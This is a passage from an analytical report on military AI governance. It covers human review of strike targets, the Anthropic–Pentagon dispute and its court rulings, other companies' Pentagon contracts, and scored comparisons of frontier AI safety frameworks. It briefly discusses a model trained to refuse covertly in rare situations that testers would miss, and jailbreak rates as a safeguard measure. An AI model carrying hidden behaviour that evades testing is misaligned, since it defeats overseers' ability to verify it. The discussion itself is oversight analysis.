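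The directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to obey the law of war, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Later reports strengthen that argument, because a warning to check again suggests that checking was feasible. The argument would be weaker if the staff had no recent images or no time to look at them, which seems unlikely for a fixed building on a list prepared years earlier.

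### "Meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to require such control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons.

The American phrase is less demanding than "meaningful human control." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that it requires broad human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" forces use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could study an area, decide to send an autonomous weapon there and let it choose what to attack. Supporters of meaningful control would want to know how well the commander could predict those choices and whether anyone could still intervene.

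Governments that use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what it requires, and "meaningful" is no easier to measure than the US directive's "appropriate". In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross made the idea more concrete by recommending a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and on those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also called for effective human supervision and a way to intervene in time.

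Several of these limits are testable. An inspector can compare a weapon's flight path with the permitted area, or its running time with the permitted duration. The directive also calls for limits on time and area, but lets the commander choose them. The Red Cross wants the law to set some of these limits, for example by keeping autonomous weapons away from places with civilians.

Although none of this was written for a cruise missile aimed at a building that people had selected, one common reading of meaningful control, which Article 36 shares, requires the person to have accurate information about the target and its surroundings. The officers who approved the Minab strike would have failed that test, though they would have met a narrower one that requires only that a person could choose and stop the weapon.

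### Ways to measure judgment

The time reviewers spend on each target is the simplest measure to collect. The White House's figures work out to 342 targets a day, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Each review could have taken much longer than four minutes, because many people can review targets at once. If 100 people had worked 12 hours a day on reviews, they would have had about three and a half hours for each target. The Pentagon would need to publish, or at least record, how long reviewers spent.

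A minimum review time could expose the worst cases, since nobody can examine a target properly in five seconds. But meeting the minimum would not show that a review was sound, because an officer could spend an hour rereading the same obsolete record. A minimum that suits a planned strike on a building would also be useless for a crew under missile attack.

Independent information would have mattered more in Minab. If, hypothetically, one record in 1,000 were wrong on a list of 13,000 targets, the list would contain 13 wrong targets. Reviewers who checked only the original records would probably approve all 13, while reviewers who used recent images that reveal 90% of the errors would approve one or two. The second source must be separate from the first, though. Two databases that both copied an old DIA label would match for the same reason that two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent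 missile.

This can become an exact requirement. Before a planned strike on a building, staff would have to compare an image from, say, the last 30 days with an older one and search public maps for schools, hospitals and homes. The software would withhold the coordinates until they had done so, unless a named officer signed an exception. An auditor could then count the targets with no recent image and the warnings that staff bypassed. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and cloud or air defences would sometimes make it impossible to meet. But even a five-year limit would have flagged the Minab record if its label dated from before the school was separated from the base.

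The rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that reviewers turn down, doesn't by itself show how carefully they review. Reviewers who reject nothing may be approving everything without looking, or the list may be excellent. Suppose they approve all 13,000 targets. By the rule of three, the share of targets that are wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong ones the reviewers catch, is probably below 0.023%. That would be true if one target in 10,000 were wrong and the reviewers caught them all, or if one in ten were wrong and they caught none. Setting a minimum rejection rate would make things worse, because staff could meet it by adding a few obviously bad targets and rejecting them.

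Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors, as they could for doctors. In an exercise at wartime speed, they could add schools with old military labels and real military sites that look doubtful to a target list, then count how many of each the reviewers reject. The exercise would have to use the same software but be kept well apart from any system that can pass coordinates to a weapon.

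As with the Patriot, a low error rate is not enough on its own, because one wrong target in 13,000 can be a school full of children. Any pass mark for reviewers should therefore be stricter for buildings where a mistake could kill many civilians.

### The defence of a flexible standard

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up the directive's ambiguities, including the phrase on human judgment. The Pentagon has a good reason for some of the vagueness, because the directive covers weapons as different as a ship's defences against a swarm of missiles, a torpedo that homes in on a submarine and an armed drone over a city. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship unprotected, but it would be reckless to let the drone choose its own targets because the ship's guns do.

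Human involvement can also come at different stages. For missile defence, people can do most of their thinking beforehand, by deciding where to put the battery, which flight paths it may fire on and when to leave automatic mode on. When the target is a fixed building, they can examine it for days. A single number for both cases would be wrong for at least one, and an exact rule written for today's weapons might fit later ones badly.

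This is a convincing argument against a single pass mark for all weapons, but it does not justify leaving individual weapons without one. The officials who conduct the two senior reviews already have to decide whether the human judgment over a particular system is appropriate. They could write down what this requires: what the operator must know, how recent that information must be, how long the operator has, and how many planted errors a trained crew must catch. Whoever approves semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software would need to do the same, since the directive does not require senior review for either. The figures could stay classified as long as the testers and the congressional committees could see them.

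## Limits on military use: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Directives can limit what weapons may do, and suppliers can also set limits in their contracts, as Anthropic did for the military's use of its Claude models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two of those limits. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

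### How a usage policy became a contract term

AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. The Pentagon and its contractors accepted a special version of Anthropic's policy, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic restricted for other customers, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

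For about two years the Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. The January 2026 strategy then required "any lawful use" language in all Pentagon AI contracts.

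In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He considered surveillance mainly a legal problem, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was "not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

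A limit based on reliability can end when a model passes a good enough test, so the parties could have agreed on an error rate and a review date. No test result would remove the main objection to mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective.

### From an ultimatum to a designation

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger in one case and as essential in the other. Anthropic refused on February 26.

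The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

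Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and to an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in an operation. Media reports connected the questions with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

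The Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His message is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage, though the department may have thought a signed contract would reduce the risk.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on August 27. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that decision in detail.

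| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
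| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Justified by urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict on the Pentagon's motive but not on what a supply chain risk is, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on the timing, since the department had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's refusal. Both motives may have been present, but the limits had been in force for two years before the designation, which supports Lin's view that the refusal alone doesn't explain it.

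The appeals judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The majority read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the word should be read in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and so required deliberate and deceptive subversion. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

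The practical result favours the Pentagon. Even after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

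### The case for "any lawful use"

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove an AI company's management. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden missions, a commander using several companies' products would have to follow several private codes as well as the law of war. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but a crew with a minute to respond to a missile could not wait for a company's answer.

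Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and Lin found no evidence that it can. The security argument does not depend on such access. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. At the hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

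Testing reduces this risk without removing it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. But a model trained to refuse only in a rare situation would pass if the testers never tried that situation.

This is a weakness, but other suppliers share it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause could still train hidden refusals into its next version, and the clause would not help a tester find them. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic in particular, but a company that announces its limits in advance seems less likely to be hiding others than one that says nothing.

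### The case for a supplier's limits

Amodei argues that a form of surveillance can be legal only because nobody foresaw it. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to go through such records by hand, they could follow only a limited number of people. A language model could combine the records of millions of people, and each purchase might still be lawful. "Any lawful use" would permit this until Congress or a court intervened.

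The argument for limiting the model's use in weapons rests on what Anthropic knows about it. Anthropic has seen the model fail in training and testing, and may know of weaknesses that a buyer would discover only in use. Manufacturers of other dangerous products also tell customers when not to use them. The Pentagon can run its own tests and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does, so Anthropic's opinion should not be final. But that opinion is still evidence, and the Pentagon would be unwise to discourage suppliers from giving it.

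Neither argument gives Anthropic a right to a military contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's systems to another one. Anthropic's lawyer argued on appeal that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government would then have kept the final decision without labeling the company a danger. The appeals court answered that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but a poor one for Hegseth's original ban on all business with the company.

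### Could anyone fail either test?

Both formulas look stricter than they are.

| Question | Anthropic's two prohibitions | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the words mean? | The two parties, then a court if they disagree | The Pentagon's lawyers, then a court if a case reaches one |
| Who can see classified use? | The Pentagon and its contractors, but not Anthropic | The same |
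| What follows from a breach? | Anthropic could try to enforce the contract, if it found out | Whatever penalty the broken law carries |

"Lethal autonomous warfare" could cover several things. News reports, including Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), describe the limit as a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which sounds narrower. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it, but a supplier might not call it *fully* autonomous. Copying the directive's definition into the contract would settle whether such a weapon is banned, but the ban would still not cover cases where Claude ranks targets and an officer approves them.

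The term "mass surveillance" does not specify how many people must be watched. Following one suspect clearly doesn't qualify and profiling every adult in a city clearly does, but it is unclear whether searching the records of 5,000 people at a protest would. A testable clause could require a named official's approval for any search that covers more than a stated number of Americans. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector could count the searches that exceeded it.

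"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it seems, even with statutes and courts behind it. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the law of war does not settle how certain an attacker must be about a target. People under secret surveillance rarely learn enough to sue. In practice the department would usually judge the legality of its own conduct, which it already has to do without the clause. The clause therefore adds almost no restriction that a user could breach, and mainly prevents a supplier from adding its own.

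The largest gap in Anthropic's limits is that the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Its policy was "a purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means of enforcing. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation, Michael listed the question among the reasons for the designation. That may discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

The military version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. A better arrangement could have a cleared inspector, perhaps from the department's inspector general office, examine the highest-scoring prompts and a random sample of the rest. The inspector could then tell Congress how many broke the contract without revealing the operations. This method would miss violations with low scores unless the random sample was large, and an independent reviewer would have to check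 how the scores worked.

The September ruling also weakens the last item, the consequence of a breach, because it can deter suppliers from enforcing their limits. Under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon dislikes can count as a supply chain risk for that reason. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk designation.

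### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars using them to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on rules the Pentagon largely writes for itself, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing the directive, without amending the contract. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

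OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI could notice some violations that Anthropic could not, which would make OpenAI's weaker wording easier to enforce. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked, but he runs a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so the remark is weak evidence. No outside party has published a test of the arrangement.

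The Pentagon's arrangement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the appeals court's reasoning. A company that runs filters on a live service has more power to "deny" its function during an operation than one that hands over a finished model, so by the majority's definition, OpenAI could be a supply chain risk too. The Pentagon accepted the arrangement anyway, which suggests that it cared less about a supplier's ability to interfere than about whether the supplier had agreed to its terms.

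Google once had the clearest rule of the three. In its 2018 AI principles, written after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google pledged not to develop weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Outsiders could have compared a known contract with that pledge, although Google would have judged any dispute. In February 2025 Google removed both commitments. In the new text, it promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

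In April 2026, *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. "Not intended for" is weaker than a prohibition, and the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" without defining it.

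Some employees disagreed with their companies' positions. The appeals court's docket lists a brief that OpenAI and Google staff signed in a personal capacity in support of Anthropic.

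## Twelve companies' safety frameworks scored against risk-management criteria

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its frontier models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks are more precise than the lists of principles from 2018 and 2019, and researchers have scored twelve of them line by line.

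### From the Seoul pledge to if-then rules

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025. Six of the companies that had promised one, including France's Mistral, had not published it.

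The Seoul pledge is much like the older principles because it doesn't define "severe" or "adequately". Each company had to define these terms itself, and most used an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, its safeguards must reach a matching level.

To write such a rule, a company first describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by coaching an amateur through making a pathogen. It then decides how much ability would make that disaster noticeably more likely, and tests its models for that ability during development and before release. If a model reaches that threshold, the company needs stronger filters on dangerous requests, closer monitoring of users or better protection against theft of the model. If it cannot provide these, it holds the model back or stops developing it. The advantage is that the company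 chooses its response before it knows which product the rule will delay.

Laws in California and the EU now refer to such frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a second one in May to explain how it complies with those laws.

### One threshold, word by word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft to a matching standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to the public.

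| Words in the threshold | Can a tester measure them? |
|---|---|
| "Novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Yes, by recruiting such people, once "basic" has a definition |
| Assistance compared with tools available in 2021 | Yes, with a control group that has only those tools |
| "Known" threats | Partly, since a tester can list them but must use harmless substitutes |
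| "Enables them to create" | Only indirectly, through tasks that need similar skills |
| "Meaningful" | No, because OpenAI gives no amount |

A tester could give one group of novices the tools available in 2021 and a second group the same tools plus the model, then ask both groups to do the same harmless laboratory task. If the true success rates were 10% without the model and 20% with it, a test with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But OpenAI has not specified whether doubling a novice's chance of success is "meaningful", so the company could judge the same result meaningful or not.

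Such experiments, called human uplift trials, are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it graded had run one on the flagship model it examined.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is more exact. One sign is OpenAI making generational advances, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. Anyone with the dates could check the speed, although people may disagree about what counts as a generation. But this sign appears only after months of very rapid progress, when the danger may already have arrived. OpenAI's other sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could come earlier but is harder to measure.

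In 2026 an OpenAI model, Astra, reached one of the Critical thresholds. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the coming model. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

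The case shows that a threshold can have practical effects. OpenAI warned the public before it was certain, as a cautious company should, and outsiders could look up what the rule then required. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt can end. By mid-August it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

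### Scores from 8% to 34%

The most detailed comparison of frameworks, which first appeared in December 2025, covers twelve companies and uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept in each area. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

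The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, setting tolerances and thresholds, putting safeguards in place, and governance.

| Company | Finding risks | Tolerances and thresholds | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
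| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

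The last row scores an imaginary company that adopted the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores cannot all be due to criteria that are impossible to meet. The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also picks out cases where the scorers were generous. A company well behind the frontier may also find it easy to promise strict measures that it does not expect to need, and companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the criteria.

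The gap between the median and the best score is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best is 75%. Companies could copy existing governance methods from banks and nuclear operators, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. In setting tolerances and thresholds, even the combined best score is only 39%, and the researchers suggest that some of the necessary methods may not have been invented yet.

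### Harm without a probability

A risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. The study's example of a complete tolerance is a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies had published anything similar, and none had described how it would choose a tolerance.

Several companies had specified how severe a harm would be but not how likely. OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for malicious use is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. Both severity and likelihood are needed, because a company that would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster each year could publish the same sentence as one that would accept one in a million,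 while tolerating 10,000 times the risk.

The frameworks gave equally few numbers for safeguards. None set a limit such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. By the rule of three, about 300 independent attempts without a success would support that figure. But a success rate may be the wrong measure, because others can copy a prompt that works. The skilled effort needed to find the first working prompt would probably be more informative.

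### "Will" becomes "may"

Companies also kept much freedom over when their rules apply. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged a risk material and unjustifiable. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study and weakened some of their commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. The next version replaced the figure with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance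 function", which makes it harder to check whether the right people approved a decision.

Some thresholds depended on competitors. Meta's Critical threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it would not apply if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this flexibility, arguing that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage against less careful ones. That is a real problem, but the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it if every company adjusts to the others.

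Few companies had arranged independent checks of their work. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for putting its framework under its existing internal auditors, though it was unclear whether they would examine AI risks or only paperwork. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures work. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

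### Scoring a document

The study covers what companies wrote, and a company may do better or worse than its framework. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing, although it had committed to sharing test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that found companies kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft.

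The criteria also don't measure quality. A company that set its threshold far too high or hired an incompetent auditor could score as well as one that did neither. Choosing between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is also a matter of judgment, so a difference of one or two points, such as that between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33%, means very little.

Some of the researchers had a stake in the benchmark too, because they had helped design the risk-management model from which the criteria come. SaferAI, the non-profit behind this series of ratings, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reason for every score, with quotations, so readers can check G42's marks.

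Several of the documents are also out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published newer versions, and Anthropic's no longer included the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

### A panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a different approach to grading nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. The index uses 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts did the grading, though not all of them graded every area. They had evidence up to June 3 and could weight each indicator as they chose. The institute then averaged their grades. The table also includes the safety-framework grades from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

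| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in the study of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D+ | D | 16% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not scored |

A panel of reviewers can use evidence that a checklist leaves out. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no frameworks of their own, but their grades rose slightly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. A reviewer can also decide that one serious flaw outweighs many small merits. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though Anthropic's average grade still rose.

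The drawback is that nobody can trace a grade to a particular sentence. xAI's grade fell from D+ to D although its framework had not changed since August 2025, so the difference must come from other evidence or from the reviewers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. If five reviewers grade an area, one reviewer who changes a grade from B to D+ can lower the average by a third of a grade, the difference between C+ and C.

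The two assessments agree on the leaders and on some of the main weaknesses, including the shortage of numerical thresholds and independent audits. This agreement counts for less because the Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for frameworks, and its evidence, from SaferAI, so only the judgments were separate. The assessments differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. The study scored the two companies almost equally, partly because it penalised Google DeepMind for vague wording.

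### What an audit of practice would need

Someone has to examine companies' internal practices to find out whether they do what they promise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify companies' claims about safety and security, and judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors would need access to the inside of the model, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and staff for interviews. For OpenAI's biology threshold, an auditor could check which version of the model the testers examined, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and whether the advisory group recommended stronger safeguards than the leaders approved. None of this would require publishing dangerous details or trade secrets, because an auditor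 could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and publish only the conclusions.

The review would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Such models matter because they can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of one model had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

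Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today cannot rule out such deception.

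It is hard for auditors to be independent because the companies they examine usually pay them. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on these companies. Several of the group work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. Two are from SaferAI. These interests are a reason to supervise auditors, which the proposal also recommends.

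Audit findings would state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change, for example after a major update. This would have helped with Upstart's lending model, which changed during the monitor's analysis. Vague commitments would still limit what an audit can prove. If a framework requires safeguards after "meaningful" assistance, an auditor can report what the tests found and how the company interpreted them, but will struggle to prove that the company broke its own rule. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own measures and criteria.

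### Is risk science too young for numbers?

Companies reply that nobody yet knows how to calculate these risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misaligned models, because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

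The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which comes from outside the industry, also finds no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking a model's abilities to it. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails from long records of similar parts, but no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics. An invented probability could also do harm, since a company under pressure to release a model might lower its estimate to below the limit.

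The reply works much better against demands to prove that a model meets a numerical risk tolerance than against demands to choose a tolerance. Choosing one means deciding how much risk to impose on other people, a moral and political judgment that the company would still have to make even with better science. Regulators set safety targets for aircraft that testing alone cannot confirm, and engineers still use them to judge how cautious to be. A company could publish the limit it considers right and its own estimate of the model's risk, with a wide margin of error, and explain its reasoning for both so that critics could dispute specific claims.

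Companies lost many marks for reasons unrelated to probability. A company can appoint an internal auditor, name the people who can stop a release and promise outside testers that they may publish, all without new science. The field's youth also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed a figure it had already chosen. The company may have found that doubling the pace of research was a poor warning sign, but it published no clear explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

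## Anthropic's scaling policy when its thresholds came near

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the twelve safety frameworks and scored highest. The 2023 version included a promise to stop developing a dangerous model if safeguards were not ready. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the policy's thresholds, but by then the policy no longer included that promise.

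### The promise of 2023

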